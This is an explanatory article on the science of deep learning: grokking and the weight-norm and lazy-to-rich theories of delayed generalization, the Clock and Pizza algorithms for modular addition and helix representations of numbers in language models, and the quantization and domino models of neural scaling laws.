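Z₀ = sum of |E_k|² over all numbers k

They assumed that the embeddings, once centered at zero and rescaled, move steadily downhill on this loss. The embeddings then behave as if springs were pulling them into parallelograms.

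The numerator alone would fall to zero if all the embeddings shrank to zero. Dividing by Z₀ prevents this. Doubling every embedding multiplies both ℓ₀ and Z₀ by four, so the loss gives the embeddings no reason to grow or shrink together, and Z₀ stays constant. The paper lists a second conserved quantity, the sum of the embeddings, C, but its proof leaves out a term. The full calculation gives

dC/dt = (2ℓ₀ / Z₀²) C

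While ℓ₀ is above zero, C is therefore constant only if it is zero. The theory subtracts the average embedding, so C starts at zero and stays there. Together, the conserved quantities C and Z₀ prevent the embeddings from collapsing to a single point, because that point would have to be zero and Z₀ would then be zero too.

Each dimension of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so it is enough to follow one. If R is the list of all the embeddings' values in that dimension, its motion is

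dR/dt = −H R

where the matrix H describes how strongly the embeddings pull on one another. (This leaves out the rescaling that keeps Z₀ constant, which doesn't affect the shape of the arrangement.) Any arrangement is a sum of basic patterns, the eigenvectors of H, and each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt) at a rate given by its eigenvalue λ.

Two patterns never shrink, because they break no parallelogram: shifting all the numbers by the same amount, and stretching an evenly spaced line. Their eigenvalues are zero. All the other patterns are departures from the line, and the slowest of them shrinks at a rate given by the third-smallest eigenvalue, λ₃. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step for the embeddings, the time to form the line is therefore roughly

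steps ≈ 1 / (λ₃ η)

If λ₃ is zero, the line never forms. For example, training on just 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 spaces 0, 1 and 2 evenly but does not fix the position of 3.

The team calculated this for the numbers 0 to 9, which have 55 possible sums. A random training set becomes likely to fix the line once it contains about 40 percent of them, or 22. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 changed sharply at about the same fraction. This match is the theory's best result, since the predicted threshold comes from the training sets alone, without any fit to the networks. The threshold is for forming the line, which doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. For example, no other sum has the same total as 0 + 0, so a network that hasn't trained on it can't infer the answer from the geometry.

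Above the threshold, λ₃ grows on average with the amount of data, so the predicted time falls, as Power and colleagues had observed. The number of steps in real training also fell, but it did not match the predicted values, and embeddings in a network took a similar but not identical path to the line. Trained networks also usually formed fewer parallelograms than their data allowed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the timing differs because the theory leaves out the decoder, which in real training learns at the same time as the embeddings.

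Leaving out the decoder also means that nothing in the theory can memorize the training data. The theory therefore predicts when the embeddings will line up, but doesn't explain why the network fits the training data so long before that.

### Four phases of learning

The team studied the delay by training the toy model with many settings, using 45 of the sums for training and 10 for testing. They sorted the runs by when accuracy passed 90 percent.

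| Phase | Training sums | Test sums | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Within 100,000 steps | Less than 1,000 steps later | Embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much |
| Grokking | Within 100,000 steps | Also within 100,000 steps, but at least 1,000 steps later | Between comprehension and memorization |
| Memorization | Within 100,000 steps | Not reached | Fast decoder with little weight decay |
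| Confusion | Not reached | Not reached | Fast decoder with strong weight decay |

Liu and colleagues explain the diagram as a competition between the decoder and the embeddings. A fast decoder with little weight decay can learn a separate answer for every sum before the embeddings have moved far, which leaves little error to move them further. Strong weight decay keeps a fast decoder too simple to fit even the training data. If the decoder is extremely slow, the model generalizes, but late, because the decoder still has to learn the answers.

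Here, a "phase" is a region of settings whose boundaries depend on the chosen cut-offs. The term doesn't imply that the network itself changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) tested whether transformers learning arithmetic change in that way. It found no entropy barrier between memorization and generalization, meaning that a scarcity of intermediate networks did not delay the change. It instead compares grokking to the slow settling of glass.

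The 2022 team also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53. Generalization coincided with the embeddings forming a circle, the natural shape for numbers that wrap around. (The next section explains how networks calculate with such circles.) Strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. Some weight decay on the decoder also helped a great deal, unlike in the toy model, so the toy model's diagram doesn't carry over exactly. The team conjectures that the transformer's much longer embeddings explain the difference.

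### Large weights and slow generalization

The parallelogram theory requires knowing the ideal arrangement of the embeddings, which nobody knows for photographs or film reviews. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) therefore studied the weight norm w, which is defined for every network as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They trained networks with w fixed at different values and recorded the training and test loss for each.

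Plotted against w, the training loss looks like an L. It is high for small norms, where the network can't fit the data, and stays near zero above some critical norm w_c. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point near w_c. A network that starts with a norm well above w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly. The training loss then gives it almost no reason to move, and the main remaining force is weight decay of strength γ:

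w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−γt)

The network generalizes when its norm has fallen from the starting value w₀ to w_c, which takes

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

A network that starts at twice the critical norm would need about 7 units of time with γ = 0.1 and about 69 with γ = 0.01. Liu writes in the essay *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics* that this predicted inverse law sounded too good to be true. It held over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay for a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. For networks trained on images of handwritten digits, it held for weight decay between 0.1 and 1, but networks with weaker decay generalized sooner than predicted.

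The theory also suggested that training on few examples, with the initial weights multiplied by a constant, could cause grokking on other kinds of data. The team tried this with 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the network's test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the training images. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times their usual size, a network fitted the training data within about 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000, though the change was less sharp.

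The third case was a network that predicted a property of molecules. With 200 training examples and weights three times their usual size, its test loss dropped suddenly after about 10,000 steps. This run had no weight decay, so the formula above can't explain the drop. *Omnigrok* attributes it to some implicit pressure in the training process.

Arithmetic networks grok even with ordinary initial weights, and the explanation connects the two MIT papers. With disordered embeddings, the decoder has to memorize on the order of p² separate sums, where p is the number of symbols, but with orderly embeddings it only has to distinguish about p totals. The orderly solution therefore needs a smaller weight norm, and ordinary initial weights are too large for it. For images of digits, the raw pixels are already a good representation, so there is less to gain from learning a better one.

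In the arithmetic transformer, the norm rose during memorization and fell before the end of training. This is only a correlation, but the team also intervened by holding the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

### Does the weight norm cause the delay?

The best-known example of grokking was already hard to explain with the simple version of this theory. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took almost a million steps, and according to the theory, a network without any pressure towards smaller weights should never generalize. As with the molecules, one has to assume that training put some implicit pressure on the weights.

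In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark soon proposed a different measure, the linear mapping number, which is roughly the number of different linear rules that a network applies to its inputs. To calculate it, they move in a straight line between each pair of inputs and check whether the output also moves in a straight line. They then put the results in a matrix and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is 1 if one rule covers all N inputs, and N if every input has its own rule.

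On three algorithmic tasks, this number fell between memorization and generalization, and its relation to the test loss was linear. The weight norm's relation to the test loss was more complicated. This number also makes more sense than the weight norm as a measure of complexity, since a network can have very large weights and still compute something simple. But a close correlation during training doesn't show that compression causes generalization.

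Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or embeddings. They mapped the whole landscape of solutions for one Gaussian process and saw no clear sign of the spherical zone around w_c that *Omnigrok* describes. They propose a more general mechanism in which a complex solution that fits the data is easy to reach, a simple one is hard to reach, and a penalty on complexity slowly moves the model from the complex solution to the simple one. The linear example shows that grokking doesn't require learning a representation, but it needed two training points, three irrelevant extra inputs and carefully chosen initial weights, so it is weak evidence of how common grokking is.

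The most influential rival theory doesn't need a penalty. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue that a grokking network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns features that generalize. Training is called lazy when the features barely change and the network only learns how to combine them, and rich when the features change. According to the theory, grokking requires initial features that suit the task badly, enough data to generalize but not so much that test performance keeps pace with training, and a network that starts out lazy. Kumar and colleagues could control grokking on MNIST and in small transformers, among other cases, by adjusting how lazy the network was.

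Large initial weights are one way to make a network lazy, so this theory also explains why *Omnigrok*'s recipe worked. *Position* (2025) accordingly describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also keeps the idea of a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data, analysing it mathematically as a fast lazy phase followed by a slow move to the rich solution. Weight decay can speed up this move, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still called it unclear whether the weight norm itself causes the delay.

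Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, gave another reason why weight decay might matter. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, without changing any of its answers. Eventually the computer rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1, and the example then contributes almost nothing to further learning. With two candidates and standard 32-bit numbers, a lead of 17 for the right answer is enough to cause this. The team found that a version of the softmax that avoids these errors let networks grok without weight decay. This explanation can't cover every case, since *Omnigrok*'s digit networks and the main toy model both trained on squared error, which involves no softmax.

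### What the timing reveals

The inverse law for weight decay has held up better than its original explanation. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derived a similar law from the idea of lazy and rich training. Weight decay keeps pulling the network's outputs slightly away from their targets, so some error remains even after the network classifies every training example correctly. For a network with one hidden layer, the share of each component of the target that remains as error is

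2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ measures how easily small changes to the weights can move the output in that direction. With λ = 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 keeps an error of 2 percent, while one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50 percent. The remaining error is thus proportionally largest where the current features are weakest, and it drives the growth of new features that suit the task. The time this takes is proportional to

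1 / (learning rate × weight decay)

Pracher and colleagues tested this on a grid of 7,560 small networks trained on addition modulo 23, and on another of 1,890 transformers. In both grids, networks memorized when the product of learning rate and weight decay was small, grokked in a band above that, and failed at stronger decay or very high learning rates. This resembles the 2022 phase diagrams, but here a theory predicts the shape of the boundaries. The researchers fitted the curves' constants to the observed boundaries, so the theory doesn't predict their exact positions. The derivation also assumes squared error and a type of network that excludes standard transformers.

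Pracher and colleagues also point out that some linear models, whose features never change, follow the same timing law. Neither their timing measurements nor *Omnigrok*'s can therefore identify the mechanism. They tracked a network's features directly and found that structure suited to modular addition kept growing after training accuracy levelled off.

### Two speeds of learning

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026) disagree with a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich theory, under which the representation should hardly improve until test accuracy starts to rise. They split each network into its final linear layer (the readout) and everything before it. To measure how robust the representation was, they projected the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and found the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes could still be separated at least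 half the time. A lower number means greater robustness.

In every arithmetic and logic task they tried, this number started falling before test accuracy rose, and 5 to 50 percent of its total fall on test data came in that early period. Meanwhile, the readout adapted mainly to the training examples. On this account, grokking happens because the readout learns faster than the representation. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues described a similar competition between decoder and embeddings in 2022. That part of the MIT work now has support from other tasks and from measurements that don't require knowing the geometry of the right answer.

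The evidence for grokking outside arithmetic looks weaker. Chou and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment and found that the representation got worse early in training and that final test accuracy was only about 80 percent, which is low for MNIST. Both the delay and the damage disappeared when they used ordinary initial weights and the full training set. They conclude that the unusual settings had harmed the network and that, unlike in arithmetic, the late rise in accuracy did not come from a gradually improving representation. *Omnigrok* showed that delayed generalization can be produced on images, but its MNIST result is poor evidence that the same process occurs in normal training.

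In *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking* (June 2026), Liu reported using grokking as a test problem for an AI research agent. The agent monitored more than 100 quantities during training, formed hypotheses from them, and tested new training strategies, 108 of which made grokking happen sooner. Because so many strategies shorten the delay, the success of any one of them, including fixing the weight norm, is limited evidence about what causes the delay.

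## 2023–2025: How networks add numbers on a circle

The circle that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues found in a transformer's embeddings doesn't by itself explain how the network uses the positions of two numbers to find the position of their sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. A team from Tegmark's and Andreas's groups soon named this method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the two methods are really different and whether large language models add in a similar way.

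### The Clock

On a clock face, 8 + 6 = 2, because the numbers start again after 12. If each number n is at an angle of 30n degrees, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

A network works with coordinates instead of angles. For addition modulo p, it places the number a at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

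The whole number k sets the spacing of consecutive numbers. On an ordinary clock face, p is 12 and k is 1. The network then finds the position of the sum by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

Here 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0), so the formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60 degrees. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by how well it lines up with this point:

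Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Networks get a clearer result by adding the scores from several circles with different values of k. With k = 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart, so 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and each neighbour a total of zero.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, but removing everything else lowered its loss by 70 percent. The network built up this method gradually during training, well before its accuracy on new sums jumped.

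### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. Attention makes this possible, because the attention weights depend on the inputs and multiply the vectors that a head copies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, so it could only add the two embeddings in fixed proportions. Model B had ordinary attention. Both formed circles, but the team concluded that Model B uses the Clock and Model A the Pizza. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two models.)

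The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 this is (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle at 210 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, but some are on the opposite side, such as the midpoint of 0 and 2 at 30 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

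Doubling the angle removes the difference between the two sides, since twice 30 is 60, and twice 210 is 420, which is also 60 after a full turn. If the midpoint is (x, y), absolute values are enough to do this approximately:

first coordinate ≈ |x| − |y|

second coordinate ≈ (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 8 and 6, the results are 0.32 and 0.61. These give a point at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2. An MLP can compute an absolute value with two units that replace negative values with zero, so the network doesn't need attention to multiply anything. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this method. In one network the team analyzed, 44 units worked on a single circle.

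The Pizza's scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, whose midpoint is the centre. A single Pizza therefore cannot distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. The Clock can, because it adds the angles and never uses the midpoint.

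No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs almost are. With k = 1, the factor for two numbers 29 apart is only 0.03. Additional circles also help with this, because numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues tested the two models in several ways. One test compared the gradients of a score with respect to the two embeddings, which describe how the score responds to small changes in each. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on the score, so the gradients are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

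A second measure, distance irrelevance, takes the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averages it over the differences, and divides it by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on the difference, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor.

The team also isolated circles by deleting everything else from the embeddings. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8 percent of all sums right and failed completely at certain values of a − b. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

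| Measure | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A figure of 75 percent may look high for the wrong formula, but the two formulas are very similar. Averaged over all pairs, the share of a pure Pizza's variance that the Clock formula explains is

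(average of |cos|)² / (average of cos²) = (2/π)² / (1/2) ≈ 0.81

So the better evidence is that the Pizza formula leaves almost nothing unexplained.

To find out what decides between the two methods, the team trained many networks with attention partway between the two designs:

attention used = α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention)

Networks mostly learned the Pizza when α was low and the Clock when it was high, with a fairly sharp change in between. The change came at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width makes the MLP more capable but does little for attention.

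Several of their other results make the division between the Clock and the Pizza less clear. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. A very wide network with full attention learned a Pizza, though only after several tries. The two descriptions also cover only a minority of the networks, since clean circles appeared in the embeddings of 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

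### The challenge from McGill and Mila

If small changes to a network's design produce different algorithms, an explanation of one network may reveal little about the next. Such differences would count against the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar solutions. Researchers at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, have defended the hypothesis in two papers.

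*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, you can find the remainders when their sum is divided by 3 and by 4, which are both 2. The numbers below 12 that leave remainder 2 are 2, 5, 8 and 11 when dividing by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 when dividing by 4. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

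This shortcut isn't available for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of it. Each unit in the first layer responds to a group of answers close together on one circle. Neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so with enough circles only the correct answer is in all the active groups.

The number of circles can stay small. According to one of their theorems, m randomly chosen frequencies are enough for addition modulo n if

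m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is the required probability of success, and δ is the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of the correct answer's score. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59, and seven for n = 3,481, the square of 59. In trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. Modulo 66, some frequencies correspond to exact remainders, and the networks used these more often than others.

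This unification is high-level and allows for both of the MIT team's methods. McCracken and colleagues write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could carry out the same template. A second paper makes the stronger claim that the circuits are not very different.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, consider what a unit in the first MLP layer computes before it replaces negative values with zero. They assume that it has the form

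N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that the unit has learned for the two inputs. If the shifts are equal, the formula becomes

N(a, b) = cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb)

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Each unit combines them in its own proportions, so together the units with this frequency represent a point on a disc, the same disc that the Pizza uses. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the units can represent the positions of a and b separately. This takes four coordinates, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

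The theorem assumes that the two shifts, φ and ψ, vary across units and, because a + b = b + a, that they follow the same probability distribution. It treats every case except equal shifts as the torus, which is not quite right because a constant offset between φ and ψ would also give a disc.

Under these assumptions, the Clock can't occur in this layer. This follows almost directly from the formula for N, which contains none of the products the Clock requires, such as cos wa × cos wb. The theorem therefore applies to real networks only if their units have this form.

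To check, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock and Pizza models that the MIT team had released. In a group of units with the same frequency from each model, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and both groups formed a disc. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With either kind of attention, most units responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, and the two distributions were nearly identical. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

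### What remains of the distinction

The disc is good evidence against the Clock as a description of what enters Model B's MLP. But Model B does more than add embeddings. If it used only their sum, its two gradients would match, but their similarity was only 33 percent. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the MIT team's measures on their own networks, gradient symmetry still differed considerably between the two kinds of attention, although it could not classify every network correctly. They also found product terms in some units of networks with ordinary attention, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication.

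The original Clock network also differs from a Pizza network at the MLP's output. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions there that represent the cosine or sine of the sum, and the Clock formula explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance along each. It would explain about 81 percent in a pure Pizza network.

The two designs seem to begin with much the same disc, and ordinary attention seems to add some multiplication, so the scores depend less on the distance between the two numbers. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ends of a range, which fits the mixed networks that Zhong and colleagues found. Their phrase "qualitatively different algorithms" now looks too strong, but their measurements of the two models still stand.

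Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the algorithm from the circuit, which is how the algorithm is spread across units. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with many learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same calculation with angles, but the effective number of units in the first layer ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256. None of these networks used the Pizza algorithm. They received the two numbers side by side, as the networks that formed a torus did, so this result also suggests that how a network combines its inputs matters a great deal.

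### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in three models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models added whole numbers from 0 to 99, this time without wrapping around. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a number a as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

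helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C places these nine values in the model's residual stream. A circle's period T is how far you count before returning to the same point. On the circle with period 10, the number 47 shares its position with 17 and 27, so this circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, while the line and the circle with period 100 show roughly how large the number is.

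To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to compute a + b, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. At the best layer, copying in the whole activation for a raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect. Deleting the helix from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of what the model used.

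GPT-J appears to add in three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

GPT-J needed only about one percent of the units in its MLPs to solve 80 percent of the problems. More than 70 percent of the wrong numbers it gave were off by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that require carrying, which suggests that a failure to carry was not the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage, in which the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one also score highly.

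They suggest that the circles protect against noise. The best straight line through GPT-J's activations fits almost perfectly, but adding numbers along it would give the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for totals up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time.

The paper concludes that all three models use the Clock. Its evidence for circles is strong, but the researchers couldn't find the step that multiplies the coordinates. The Pizza would also produce the angle of a + b, so a helix for the sum doesn't show which method a model used. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models, so Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use additional methods.

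Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In an invented example, one unit might favour even answers and another answers between 70 and 80. Each rule is crude, but together they can pick out the right number. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model could contain both heuristics and an exact calculation.

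Newer evidence from Llama-3.1-8B favours a shared mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 units in the layer-18 MLP that contribute to both ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. The units fall into groups that each compute the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. When the researchers copied part of the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8.

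A unit that responds to even sums looks like a heuristic on its own, but it could also be part of a circle with period 2, so the two views may describe some of the same units at different levels. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, which gives some reason to trust the model on new sums as long as it keeps using the circuit. But Feucht and colleagues found that on month questions Llama got wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63 percent of their interventions. They also had to make the circles ten times their normal size to control the model's answers, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

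## 2023–2026: Explaining why larger models do better

Researchers can take apart a network that adds numbers modulo 59 almost unit by unit. Nobody can do this for a whole language model, but its average performance follows a simple rule as it grows, and two MIT groups have tried to explain that rule by what the model represents. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. With plenty of training data, the loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

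L(N) = L∞ + A / N^α_N

L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A similar formula, with exponent α_D, describes how the loss falls as the amount of data D grows. Developers use these scaling laws to choose a model's size before they train it.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how many parameters it takes to lower the loss. In its 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind estimated α_N at about 0.34. At that value, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about eight times as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.083, it would take about 4,200 times as many.

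### Skills that come in units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model has to learn comes in discrete units. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a list of numbers, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for the k-th quantum follows a power law:

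p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

If learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text calls for it, the reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to the total frequency of those still missing:

L_n − L∞ ∝ (sum of p_k for all k > n) ≈ constant / n^α

If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so α_N = α.

If α = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k². If each quantum also needs 1,000 parameters, a network with 10,000 parameters learns 10 quanta, and the ones it misses account for 5.8 percent of all uses. A network with 20,000 parameters learns 20, and the ones it misses account for 3.0 percent. Doubling the network therefore roughly halves the reducible loss, as expected for an exponent of 1.

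Data is less efficient than size in this model. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum, the last one it can learn from D examples satisfies D × p_n = constant. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and

α_D = α / (α + 1)

With α = 1, learning twice as many quanta takes four times as much data. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

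The model explains why average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. The loss averages over many small jumps.

### Evidence from toy tasks and from Pythia

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4). In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones, and a separate set of bits identifies the subtask. As network width or the amount of training data increased, the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask dropped fairly abruptly, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but the team had built the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

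The pattern is less clear in language. When the team compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell gradually across several sizes instead of dropping at one. The theory can explain this if most predictions use several quanta, but one would also expect gradual improvement if there were no discrete units. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their "riskiest assumption".

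They also tried to find quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Tokens with similar gradients presumably depend on the same parts of the network, so the team grouped them into clusters. Many clusters made sense, including one that contained the next items in numbered sequences.

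The sizes of the clusters give a rough test of the power law. Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083, excluding the largest model, which broke the trend. The frequencies of the quanta should therefore fall as 1/k^1.083. The cluster sizes gave an exponent of about 1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. It also assigns each token to a single quantum, although their results suggest that most tokens need several.

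The exponent of 0.083 may be too low. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that leaving L∞ out of a fit can reduce the exponent by more than half. If the true value is closer to Chinchilla's 0.34, the theory predicts an exponent of about 1.34 for the quanta, and the clusters would fit that just as well. The cluster measurement is therefore too imprecise to confirm the theory's central prediction.

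### The domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, a paper by members of both Tegmark's and Gore's groups, trained a network on two of the odd-or-even tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. Under the assumption about learning time, the rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to improve quickly on the rare task just as it finished learning the frequent one. The team called this the domino effect.

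The cause seems to be the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Suppose the frequent task's gradient pushes a weight up with strength 10, and the rare task's gradient pushes it down with strength 1. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the total moves the weight up by a fixed step. Once the network has learned the frequent task, that task's gradient disappears, and the weight moves down by the same fixed step, even though the remaining gradient is ten times weaker. Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments, behaves partly like this.

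The team described the effect with three models, each simpler than the last:

- In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of all the network's parameters, and the network improves at the skill by moving along that direction.
- The Resource model drops the individual parameters and treats learning as competition for a shared resource. If u_i is the part of skill i still to be learned, the skill improves at a rate proportional to p_i u_i / (sum of all p_j u_j + N₀), where N₀ stands for wasted resources.
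- The Domino model assumes that nothing is wasted and that each skill is far more frequent than the next. The network then learns the skills strictly in order, and each takes the same time.

In the Resource model, if two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and there is no waste, the rare skill is only 40 percent complete when the frequent one is 99 percent complete. After that, nearly all the learning goes to the rare skill.

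In the Domino model, the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps, so the exponent for steps is α instead of α/(α + 1). If α is 0.34, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for steps and the Domino model predicts 0.34. DeepMind's original figure for Chinchilla was 0.28, but a later reanalysis of the same data found 0.37. The reanalysis is closer to the Domino model's prediction, but the original figure is closer to the quantization model's, so these data don't test the Domino model well. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 subtasks, the exponents changed with the optimizer's settings, and the best settings gave values between the two predictions.

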